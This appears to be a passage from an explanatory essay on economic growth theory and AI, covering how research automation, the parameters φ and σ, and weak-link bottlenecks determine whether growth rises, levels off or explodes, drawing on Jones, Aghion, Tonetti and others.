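Without such machines, the same models give a gloomier forecast than 2 percent growth forever. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports a 2024 United Nations projection that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall. Annual births have already dropped from 146 million in 2012 to 132 million in 2025. Women in rich countries have about 1.7 children on average, but keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two.

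*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) works out what follows if the decline continues. Suppose that ideas now grow by 1 percent a year, while the population, and with it the number of people finding ideas, shrinks by 1 percent a year. If φ = 1, growth is proportional to population, so it falls from 1 percent to 0.99, then 0.98, and so on. All future growth adds up to about 100 percentage points. With compounding, income levels off at about 2.7 times what it is today.

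When ideas also get harder to find, the stock of ideas stops growing at

(1 + (1 − φ) · g / (λ · η))^(1/(1 − φ))

times its present level, where g is now the initial growth rate of ideas and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. With φ = −2, λ = 1 and both rates at 1 percent, that is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. For plausible values of φ and λ, Jones finds that income ends up only 60 to 90 percent higher than today. He calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

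With a constant population, growth would fade too, but income would still rise without limit. A shrinking population finds fewer ideas every year as the number of people looking for them falls toward zero.

Jones presents falling population as a possibility, and mentions that birth rates might recover as the status of women improves or as groups with large families become a larger share of the population. A shrinking world could also keep its research effort growing for decades by training more people as researchers. But if none of this lasts, growth without AI will slow. Machines that only replaced the missing researchers could then make people much richer than they would otherwise have been by keeping growth at 2 percent, without accelerating it.

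## What do the models predict when machines do research?

Aghion and colleagues modeled a loop like Kremer's, with machines in place of people. In their models, whether growth explodes depends mainly on φ and on whether people remain essential, either in research or in making the goods that pay for the machines.

### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a long list of tasks, such as finding earlier papers, ordering supplies, running experiments and analysing data. Machines already do some of these tasks, including much of genome sequencing, and people do the rest.

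Suppose that machines do a share β (beta) of the tasks. The S researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, and K machines, each as productive as one researcher, spread out over theirs. How much research effort this adds up to depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With σ = 0.5, for example,

R = 1 / [β²/K + (1 − β)²/S].

If 1,000 researchers do every task, R is 1,000. If 1,000 machines take over half of the tasks, R doubles to 2,000. With 10,000 machines R is about 3,640, but no number of machines can raise it above 4,000, because the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do almost instantly, but only after a person has decided which matrix to invert.

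The ceiling on research effort is S · C, where

C = 1 / (1 − β)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.5, C is 4 when machines do half of the tasks and 100 when they do 90 percent of them, so automating the last few tasks raises C far more than automating the first few.

### One burst of automation

Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks and then makes no further progress. With enough machines, research effort quadruples. After that, it grows only as fast as the number of researchers, as it did before.

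If φ is below 1, a one-time increase in research effort has a level effect, meaning that it raises the stock of ideas but not the long-run growth rate. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, quadrupling research effort eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by the cube root of 4, or 1.59, which equals 23 years of growth at 2 percent. If machines take over 90 percent of the tasks, the stock of ideas ends up 4.6 times as large, which equals more than 75 years of growth at that rate. If φ = 1, quadrupling research effort permanently raises growth from 2 percent to 8 percent.

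These results assume that σ is below 1. If σ were above 1, machines could replace people in every task that matters, and buying more machines would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even if no new tasks were automated. Machines have helped with research for decades without any sign of explosive growth, so Aghion and colleagues have good reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

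### Automation that never quite finishes

AI might instead keep taking over new tasks. Suppose that each year machines take over a constant share of the research tasks that people still do. The share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. With λ = 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas is then

(g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ).

Here g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers, as in Jones's semi-endogenous model. The new term, g_C, is the growth rate of C, which is how fast automation multiplies each researcher's effect by leaving people fewer tasks to cover.

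With φ = 0.5 and a research workforce that grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent a year without automation. If σ = 0.5 and machines take over half a percent of the remaining tasks each year, g_C is 1 percent and idea growth doubles to 4 percent. If the number of researchers stops growing, automation alone can sustain idea growth of 2 percent. Steady automation can therefore sustain growth, as population growth does in Jones's model.

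In this case, growth rises to a higher constant rate rather than exploding, and some of the increase may already have happened. Computers have been taking over research tasks since the 1950s, so g_C probably already contributes to the usual 2 percent growth rate. AI would raise growth above 2 percent only if it sped up automation.

The formula also holds only if the number of machines per researcher grows faster than C. Otherwise, machines become the bottleneck instead of people. In this part of their chapter, Aghion and colleagues assume that people make all the goods, so output is A · L, where L is the number of workers. If ideas grow slowly, so does the income that pays for machines. As a result, when φ is negative, growth in ideas cannot exceed n/(−φ), where n is the population growth rate. With φ = −2 and a population growing by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 0.33 percent a year without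 automation and by at most 0.5 percent with it, however fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

### When machines do all the research

Once machines do every research task, the number of researchers drops out of the equation for new ideas:

new ideas per year = K · A^φ.

People still make the goods, and they invest a share s of output in machines. Leaving out wear and tear, the two growth rates are

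growth rate of ideas = K / A^(1−φ)

growth rate of machines = s · L · A / K.

More machines speed up the growth of ideas but make it harder to increase the number of machines by a given percentage. More ideas have the opposite effects when φ is below 1. Multiplying the two equations shows which force wins, because K cancels:

growth rate of ideas × growth rate of machines = s · L · A^φ.

If φ is above 0, the right-hand side keeps rising as ideas accumulate. Because each growth rate depends on the other, neither can lag behind for long, and the result is a Type II explosion. If φ is exactly 0 and the population is constant, both growth rates settle to a constant. If φ is below 0, the right-hand side falls as ideas accumulate, and only population growth can offset this, which is why the limit is n/(−φ).

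Complete automation of research would still produce a large level effect when φ is negative. If machine researchers suddenly became ten times as productive and φ = −2, the stock of ideas would eventually be 3.2 times as large as otherwise, compared with 2.15 times for a tenfold increase in human research effort. The effect is larger with machines because extra ideas raise income, which pays for more machine researchers.

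The threshold of zero also assumes that no research effort is wasted on duplication. If some is, growth explodes only if λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. Whole-economy estimates of this ratio lie between 0.29 and 0.4, so on past evidence, automating research alone would fall well short of making growth explode.

That evidence comes from human research, and φ could change when machines take over. An AI system that could absorb a whole field would escape the burden of knowledge. But if people have already made the easy discoveries, machines would find the rest just as hard. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might help the fishermen but "it would not change what is in the pond". Nobody yet knows how much of the historical decline in research productivity comes from each cause.

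### When machines also make the goods

If machines make all the goods, output is A · K instead of A · L, and the equation for machines becomes

growth rate of machines = s · A.

Machines can now build more machines without people, so their number grows exponentially even if nobody has a new idea. New ideas increase the growth rate. If people still do the research, the result is a Type I explosion.

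If machines do the research as well as make the goods, the explosion is of Type II, even with φ = −2. At that value, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as many machine researchers to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If people make the goods, doubling the stock of ideas only doubles the output that pays for machines, so growth falls. If machines make the goods, they keep multiplying past eight times their original number, and the doubling of ideas also doubles the speed at which they multiply.

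The table shows a path that satisfies both equations with φ = −2, starting with ideas growing by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Stock of ideas | Number of machines | Growth rate of ideas | Growth rate of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 25 | 2 | 16 | 4% | 16% |
| 37.5 | 4 | 256 | 8% | 32% |
| 43.75 | 8 | 4,096 | 16% | 64% |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

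Each time ideas double, the number of machines grows sixteenfold, to twice as many as would be needed to keep the growth rate constant. With a lower φ, each doubling would require even more machines, but the explosion would still happen. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas can therefore prevent an explosion only while people are essential for making goods or for research.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model that also sets φ at −2. Growth explodes in the model once machines do every task in both production and research. If people must always do a fixed share of the tasks, even 5 percent, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

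An explosion of this kind might not show up clearly in GDP. The models above treat output as a single good, whereas statisticians average the growth of many goods, weighting each by its share of spending. If the output of one good doubles every year but the good becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 1 percent of spending, it adds only 1 percentage point to GDP growth. Trammell (2025) shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that measured growth can even slow down while the economy's capacity to produce grows much faster than before.

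### When partial automation is enough

The case σ = 1 lies between tasks that limit everything else and tasks that machines can simply replace. Extra machines can always make up for a shortage of people, though each addition helps less than the last. Let machines do a share a_Y of the tasks in production and a share a_A of those in research, so that

output = A^η · K^(a_Y) · L^(1−a_Y)

new ideas per year = K^(a_A) · S^(1−a_A) · A^φ.

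The exponent η (eta) measures how much ideas raise output. It equals 1 if A stands for TFP. With a constant number of people, Aghion and colleagues show that growth explodes in finite time if

η · a_A / [(1 − a_Y)(1 − φ)] > 1.

The left-hand side measures how much an increase in ideas grows or shrinks on one trip around the loop. Suppose both shares and φ are one half and η = 1. If the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent, output rises and people invest more, until there are η/(1 − a_Y) = 2 percent more machines. Each extra 1 percent of machines eventually adds a_A/(1 − φ) = 1 percent to the stock of ideas. The original 1 percent increase in ideas therefore leads to another 2 percent, which leads to another 4 percent, and so on. With η = 0.25, each increase would be half as large as the one before, and the total would level off at 2 percent. When both shares and φ are one half, growth explodes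 if η is above 0.5.

The last step of the original proof of this condition was wrong, as the economist Philip Trammell discovered. He supplied a correct proof, but Jones suspected that there was a simpler one and put the question to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published its answer, which he called elegant. The trick is to replace K with u = K^(1−a_Y) and A with v = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Apart from constants and wear and tear, what remains is

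new u per year = v^(η/(1−φ))

new v per year = u^(a_A/(1−a_Y)).

Each quantity now depends only on the other, and they explode together if the product of the two exponents, which is the left-hand side of the condition, is above 1. The illustration of Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge had the same structure, with techniques in place of machines.

The condition also shows how automating production lowers the value of φ needed for an explosion. The table assumes that η = 1 and that machines do all the research.

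| Share of production tasks that machines do | Growth explodes if φ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One third | −0.5 |
| One half | −1 |
| Two thirds | −2 |
| 80 percent | −4 |
| All | any value |

If machines do the same share of research as of production, that share has to exceed one third for growth to accelerate when φ = 0.5, and three quarters when φ = −2.

Under plausible forecasts, AI could reach these thresholds, but the history of automation is a reason to doubt that σ is as high as 1. In the economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation in production, σ is 1 and income per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − a_Y. If A grows by 1 percent a year and machines go from doing a third of production tasks to doing half, growth rises from 1.5 percent to 2 percent. The share of income that goes to owners of capital also rises, from a third to a half. Machines took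 over a huge number of tasks in the twentieth century, yet both growth and capital's share stayed roughly constant in the United States.

Aghion and colleagues discuss two ways to reconcile automation with this record. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues prefer to assume that σ is below 1. Goods made by machines then become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, as food has, so capital's share need not rise. If they are right, the tasks people still do will eventually limit production no matter how many machines there are, and the case in which people make all the goods is a better guide to the long run.

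### Ideas as search and combination

The idea production function reduces the process of discovery to two exponents. Models of how researchers search for ideas can explain what determines those exponents and which of them AI might change.

One such model appears in slides by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers draw ideas at random, and the economy uses the best idea that anyone has found so far. The quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but have no upper limit. The chance that a draw is better than A is

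1 / A^b,

with b above 1. Suppose that b = 3. When the best idea so far becomes twice as good, a draw is only one eighth as likely to beat it. The improvement is twice as large on average when that does happen, so the expected progress per draw falls to a quarter. This means that φ is −2. In general φ is 1 − b, which is always negative, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make growth explode in this model, as long as people make the goods.

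Other models treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. Martin Weitzman, who called this recombinant growth in 1998, compared it to plant breeding, where new varieties can themselves be crossed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells his example of Thomas Edison, who arrived at electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas.

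The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. If somebody could test every pair and a fixed share of them worked, doubling the stock of ideas would quadruple the number of new ones. That would make φ equal to 2, and growth would explode even with constant research effort. But people can test only so many pairs. If each researcher tests ten a year and one in ten works, each finds one new idea a year no matter how many pairs remain untested, and φ is 0. The shortage of people to test ideas then limits growth, and machines could relieve it if they can both propose and run the tests.

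AI can also help by choosing what to test. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl build on Weitzman's theory and model AI as a tool for predicting which combinations will be valuable. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 molecules would make a useful drug and a laboratory can test only 500. Testing 500 at random would find an average of 0.5 useful molecules. If an AI system ranks the molecules and places eight useful ones among its top 500, testing those 500 would find eight, or 16 times as many.

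But this gain has a limit, because no ranking can make more than 100 percent of tests succeed. Once predictions are as good as they can get, further growth depends on how fast new candidates appear and how many of them laboratories can test. According to Aghion and colleagues, AI in the model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl speeds up growth along a transition path. Better search alone is therefore most naturally a level effect, possibly a very large one where successes are as rare as in drug discovery.

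### Can AI make innovation slower?

So far, better machines have meant at least as many new ideas. But AI could also weaken companies' incentive to do research by making business stealing worse.

An appendix to the chapter by Aghion and colleagues considers an extreme case of this possibility. In its model, each innovation has two steps. A new general technology appears, and then people develop a product that uses it. AI can speed up the first step. Aghion and colleagues argue that if new technologies follow one another almost instantly, people expect so little profit from developing a product that they stop doing research, and growth falls to zero.

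The surgical robot earns $50 million a year. If a better one replaces it after five years on average and the interest rate is 5 percent, the right to sell it is worth $50 million/(0.05 + 0.2) = $200 million. If the replacement comes after six months on average, the right is worth only about $24 million. A company that has to spend $100 million on human researchers to develop the robot will do so only in the first case.

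However, the equations in the appendix don't seem to imply that growth would stop. In them, a company keeps its market until people finish developing the next product, however many new technologies have appeared in the meantime. If people stopped doing research, the company would keep its profits forever, which would draw people back into research. When new technologies arrive instantly, the equations become those of Aghion and Howitt's original model, in which growth normally continues. Growth would stop only if each new technology wiped out the profits from existing products as soon as it appeared.

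Aghion and colleagues add that growth can still explode if machines can also develop the products. They also argue that if it costs money to make new technologies arrive faster, nobody will pay for it once human research has stopped, so the process would end before it halted growth.

Bazzichi and colleagues study a milder version of the problem, in which AI changes the kind of research that companies do. In the model, companies choose how far apart the ideas they try to combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often, but they bring larger advances and create more opportunities for rivals. AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages ambitious research. But it also helps rivals use the new opportunities to replace the innovator sooner, which encourages companies to combine ideas that are closer together.

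With Bazzichi and colleagues' main parameter values, companies become more ambitious until machines do about 80 percent of research tasks, and less ambitious after that. Growth keeps rising throughout because innovations arrive more often. With another set of values, ambition peaks when machines do about 25 percent of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 percent, after which more automation slows it.

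If AI makes improvements more frequent but smaller, growth can rise or fall. For example, when a 10 percent improvement arrives every two years on average, knowledge grows by about 4.8 percent a year. If AI doubles the number of improvements but shrinks each to 6 percent, growth rises to 5.8 percent. If it shrinks each to 4 percent, growth falls to 3.9 percent.

The numbers in these simulations illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any actual economy. The narrowing of research depends on the assumption that distant combinations help rivals more than nearby ones do. Without that assumption, companies always become more ambitious as automation increases. Bazzichi and colleagues also assume that the price of AI rises in step with the stock of knowledge, which keeps growth steady and rules out an explosion. Their model therefore can't be used to test whether business stealing would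 prevent one.

Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of research in two 2025 papers, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarize. He models AI as a tool that fills in the gaps between things people already know. Weak AI makes familiar topics easier to explore, so scientists stay with them, and only very capable AI leads them to try more novel research. Growth can still slow in his model, but for a different reason. More novel research leaves knowledge more thinly spread, which gives AI less to work with. The two approaches disagree even about whether better AI makes research more or less adventurous, so theory alone gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

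### Which assumptions give which kind of growth?

The table collects the long-run results, assuming that λ = 1. A dash means that the result doesn't depend on a particular value.

| What AI does | σ | φ | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over some research tasks once | below 1 | below 1 | Level effect |
| Takes over some research tasks once | below 1 | 1 | Higher constant rate |
| Takes over a constant share of the remaining research tasks every year | below 1 | between 0 and 1 | Higher constant rate |
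| Takes over a constant share of the remaining research tasks every year | below 1 | below 0 | Higher constant rate, at most n/(−φ) |
| Does all research, while people make the goods | – | above 0 | Type II explosion |
| Does all research, while people make the goods | – | below 0 | Constant rate of n/(−φ) if the population grows, otherwise fading growth |
| Makes all goods, while people do the research | – | 1 or below | Type I explosion |
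| Does all research and makes all goods | – | any value | Type II explosion |
| Does part of both | 1 | low enough automation or φ to keep η · a_A below (1 − a_Y)(1 − φ) | No explosion |
| Does part of both | 1 | high enough automation or φ to push η · a_A above (1 − a_Y)(1 − φ) | Type II explosion |
| Predicts which ideas are worth testing | – | below 1 | Level effect |
| Shortens the time for which innovators earn profits | – | – | Possibly slower growth |

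## How far can tasks that only people can do hold growth back?

As long as σ is below 1, the tasks that only people can do limit output, however many machines there are. The limit could be so high that growth accelerates for decades before output reaches it, or so low that growth barely rises above 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, try to find out which by measuring how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and projecting that contribution forward.

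### Cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did when Beethoven wrote it, while a factory worker now produces many times as much in an hour. Orchestras still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, and it also affects nursing, teaching and haircuts.

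The cost disease can slow down a whole economy. Suppose people spend half of their income on manufactured goods and half on care, σ is 0.5, and the number of workers in each sector never changes. Productivity grows by 5 percent a year in factories and not at all in care. Total output grows by about 2.5 percent a year at first. But goods get cheaper relative to care, so after 20 years they make up only 27 percent of spending, and growth is down to 1.4 percent. After 50 years they make up 8 percent, and growth is 0.4 percent. Total output never doubles, however much the factories produce.

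Care is the *weak link* in this economy, an essential task that improves slowly. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Similarly, Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

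Spending on computing also provides some evidence that σ is below 1. The share of American private business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If firms could easily replace other inputs with computing, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as its price collapsed.

Weak links can benefit the people who work on them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists also do work besides reading scans, and that work becomes more valuable when machines do the reading. Drivers may not benefit in the same way, because a self-driving car does their whole job.

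### How much of past growth came from automation?

Growth fades in the example because machines can never take over care. In the actual economy, machines kept taking over new tasks, which may be why growth did not fade.

To measure this, Jones and Tonetti used official data on output, labour and capital in American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with data on five industries. In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves as fast as machines do. This gives

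TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

Baseline growth combines the rate at which people get better at their tasks with every other source of productivity.

Because no statistical office counts automated tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

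The method also assumes that human labour was, on average, relatively expensive for the tasks that machines take over. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks such as long calculations are hard for people and easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking and handling objects.

They set σ at 0.3. The productivity of labour, as their model defines it, grew by 2.3 percent a year. But automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which by itself accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percentage points. Baseline growth was therefore about −0.1 percent a year at most. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. (TFP growth is lower here than Jones's earlier figure of 2.0 percent because this method credits to capital the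 machines that firms buy when technology improves.)

Automation also spreads machines over more tasks. In the model, this lowered the overall productivity of capital by 1 percent a year, even though individual machines kept getting better.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened. The cost disease would have set in, as machines became extremely good at a third of all tasks and made those tasks so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero by 2023. Capital's actual share rose to 42 percent.

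The result depends heavily on two uncertain numbers.

| Assumptions | Machines' lead over people (percentage points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, with half of ChatGPT's automation rate | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying because if machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, baseline growth could explain nearly all of TFP growth, and the loss might be as small as 3 percent. The claim that automation produced most of American productivity growth therefore depends at least as much on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation as on σ. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the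 answers vary.

### What is infinite productivity worth?

Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while everything else stays the same. When σ is 0.5, output Y depends on the amounts of the individual tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, as follows:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

where the α's measure the importance of each task. This works like a job with several stages, in which each term is the time that one stage takes. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals that task's share of costs. If tasks with a cost share of s become infinitely productive, their terms drop to zero and the total shrinks to 1 − s of what it was. Output is then 1/(1 − s) times as large. If a third of the job takes no time at all, workers can do 1.5 times as many jobs in a day.

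For other values of σ, each Y in the equation has the exponent −(1 − σ)/σ instead of −1. The total still shrinks to 1 − s of what it was, so output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. The table adds a case in which only 5 percent of costs remain.

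| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Nearly everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | GDP × 1.005 | GDP × 1.11 | GDP × 2.1 |
| 0.3 | × 1.009 | × 1.19 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.50 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Unlimited free software would make the country about 1 percent richer if σ is 0.3. The exact value of σ hardly matters for a share as small as software's, as long as it isn't close to 1, but it matters a great deal for a large share like that of cognitive work.

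The formula probably understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose that cognitive workers and other workers earn the same, and that everyone who loses a cognitive job moves into the remaining work and does it as well as the people already there. Twice as many people would then do that work, and with σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Not every accountant can become an electrician, so the actual gain would fall between those two figures. The formula also treats automation as a one-time event and leaves out its effect on the discovery of new ideas.

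### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti include that effect in a simulation that starts in 2020. In it, research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, which leads firms to automate more tasks. The economy then produces more and can spend more on research. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2 for the search for ideas.

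The first simulation continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. A 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4 percent better and people 0.5 percent better. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

In the second simulation, machines improve everywhere as fast as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, and a 1 percent increase in ideas makes them 10 percent better. Growth is above 6 percent by 2030 and close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In newer results that Jones showed in May 2026, growth in this case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

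In the second simulation, growth takes about 40 years to explode even if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers did. If that kind of progress began today, the same delay would put the explosion in the 2060s. The simulation's own dates are not forecasts, because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, and the real economy did not begin on that path.

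What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks.

| Tasks left to people | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth if the past continues | Long-run growth if everything automates like computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, forever | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5 percent | Falls to 0.5 percent |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36 percent | Rises towards 19 percent | Explodes |
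| None after a certain date | Rises to 100 percent | Explodes | Explodes |

The first row is a pure case of Baumol's cost disease. Growth falls to the rate at which people get better at their tasks, and nearly all spending goes on those tasks, so almost all income comes from human labour.

In the first simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. So if automation continues at its past pace, whether machines can ever do every task makes no difference to a forecast for the next few decades. In the second simulation, this starts to matter around the middle of this century.

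The figure of 19 percent is fragile. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback by Φ, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1 percent. From the historical data,

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/(1 − σ)) / 3.

In percent per year, the 0.5 is the improvement of people, the 1.7 is the rate of automation, and the 3 is the growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, Φ is close to 1, and a more exact calculation gives 0.95. Long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, or 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent. With Φ at 0.9 it would be 9 percent, and with Φ above 1 growth would explode.

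### Bottlenecks inside research

Weak links could also slow the discovery of ideas. Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge, makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). According to Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, he judges the effect of AI by the share of research spending that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and finds that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research.

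Suppose AI makes half of all research, measured by cost, free and unlimited. If σ is 0.5, the formula for infinite productivity implies that research effort doubles. With φ at −2 and λ at 1, the stock of ideas eventually ends up 26 percent larger than otherwise, which is about 12 years of growth at 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, research effort rises by only 35 percent and the stock of ideas by 10 percent. The gains are limited because the other half of the research still has to be done. For example, a laboratory may get a thousand promising molecules from an AI system in an afternoon, but it still has to make them, test them on animals and follow patients for years.

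Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, found an even smaller effect over a shorter period. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by then. Physical tasks hold research back, and four years is a short time for extra ideas to accumulate. Their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, so they regard the figure as a likely lower bound. The figure is also a poor guide to fields such as mathematics, where research involves hardly any physical work.

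### How low is σ?

Economists have seldom measured σ between tasks directly, and have more often measured how easily firms substitute capital for labour when wages change. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with an estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include cases in which firms respond to higher wages by giving whole tasks to machines. In the model, those cases are automation rather than substitution between tasks, so σ should be lower than these estimates.

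This also answers part of the objection that σ is higher over long periods. A hospital can't replace its night nurses next month, but over twenty years it could redesign its wards around sensors and robots. In the model, this adjustment is a higher rate of automation rather than a higher σ. The objection still applies if the remaining workers also become easier to replace in ways that a list of tasks doesn't capture, for example because patients come to prefer care that needs fewer nurses.

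Other evidence is mixed. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, from a study of three broad groups of occupations, but acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. *AI and Scale* (2026), which models the spread of computer vision, projects that the ease of substituting AI for labour will start above 1 and fall below it as automation spreads. It also projects that automation will reach firms with 60 percent of American employment by 2035. If this pattern holds for other kinds of AI, substitution will get harder over time, whereas the objection depends on it getting easier.

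Jones has used different values of σ, which shows how unsettled the question is. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.5 in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January, and growth eventually exploded in their main simulation. By March they had lowered it to 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives the value as 0.2. That would also explain the 19 percent rise in GDP in Jones's published essay. Conversable Economist reports that cognitive labour is half of all inputs in that calculation. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2. The September paper by Korinek and colleagues, which Jones co-authored, uses 0.5. With that value, GDP would double under the same formula.

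### Can the weak links be removed?

Some critics accept that σ is low but think that AI will remove the weak links much faster than past machines did, and that σ will therefore soon matter little.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in the same general way. In practice, the more expensive a bottleneck becomes, the more a company can earn by removing it. If care took up most of a country's spending, inventors would work mainly on care.

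One way to remove a bottleneck is to reorganize work so that nobody needs to do the task. An online shop, for example, needs no cashier. Jones and Tonetti allow for this to some extent, since they treat a new way of achieving the same result as an improvement in how machines do the task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but their tools have changed from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs to satellite-guided tractors. Past reorganization is therefore already included in the historical automation rate, and the objection works only if reorganization speeds up. Coey's argument about incentives is a good reason to expect some acceleration. But schools and hospitals have been expensive for decades, and the prospect of large profits has not yet removed the need for teachers and nurses.

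Coey also questions the assumption that either a machine or a person does each task, since many people work with AI on the same task. If a nurse with an AI monitoring system can look after twice as many patients, the weak link gets stronger even though the nurse is still essential. This could matter a lot, because in the simulations people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti chose that number largely by judgement, and it is also the long-run growth rate in the scenario where people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

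Coey's most ambitious suggestion is to add "digital workers" to the model as a third kind of input. Their numbers would grow with investment in AI, which could make up for the slow growth of the human workforce. But in his equation, digital workers contribute to a task in the same way as any other machine, so they would speed up growth only by doing tasks that machines can't do now or by improving faster. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will spread to the remaining tasks.

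Historical data may be a poor guide to that. Bayesian Investor notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Earlier machines each did one job, whereas what an AI system learns from one task now helps it with others. Coey adds that AI could change φ and λ themselves by making it easier for scientists to combine earlier work and choose promising experiments. Both are right that a trend based on earlier technologies, such as tractors and spreadsheets, can't rule out a break from that trend. Jones and Tonetti's second simulation allows for a break, but its speed is based on the computer industry, and AI could move faster or slower.

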